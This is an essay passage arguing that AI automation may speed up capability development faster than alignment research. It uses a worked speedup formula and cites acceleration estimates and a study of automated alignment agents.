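If safety research needs six years and AI development needs three, safety research has to speed up more than twice as much as development to finish first. If both sped up equally, safety research would still take twice as long.

There is reason to expect the opposite. Developers can usually measure what they want, such as a better score on a test, while alignment researchers have to rely on stand-ins. The share of the work that still needs people then matters a great deal. If people must do a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

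1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people, and people still have to do a third of safety research but only a tenth of development. Safety research then goes about 2.9 times faster, so its six years shrink to two. Development goes 9.2 times faster, so its three years shrink to four months. These numbers are invented and far above the twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. In this example, making the AI even faster would hardly help, but halving the share of safety research that needs people would make that research go nearly twice as fast.

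Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, five agents would need 90 days to run 150. Other failures are too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

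Companies can now move AI agents from development to safety research in an afternoon, whereas a human chip designer can't become a safety researcher overnight. During a pause, companies could put nearly all their agents on safety. The agents would need no retraining, but they would need chips, which OpenAI's leaders declined to give its Superalignment team.
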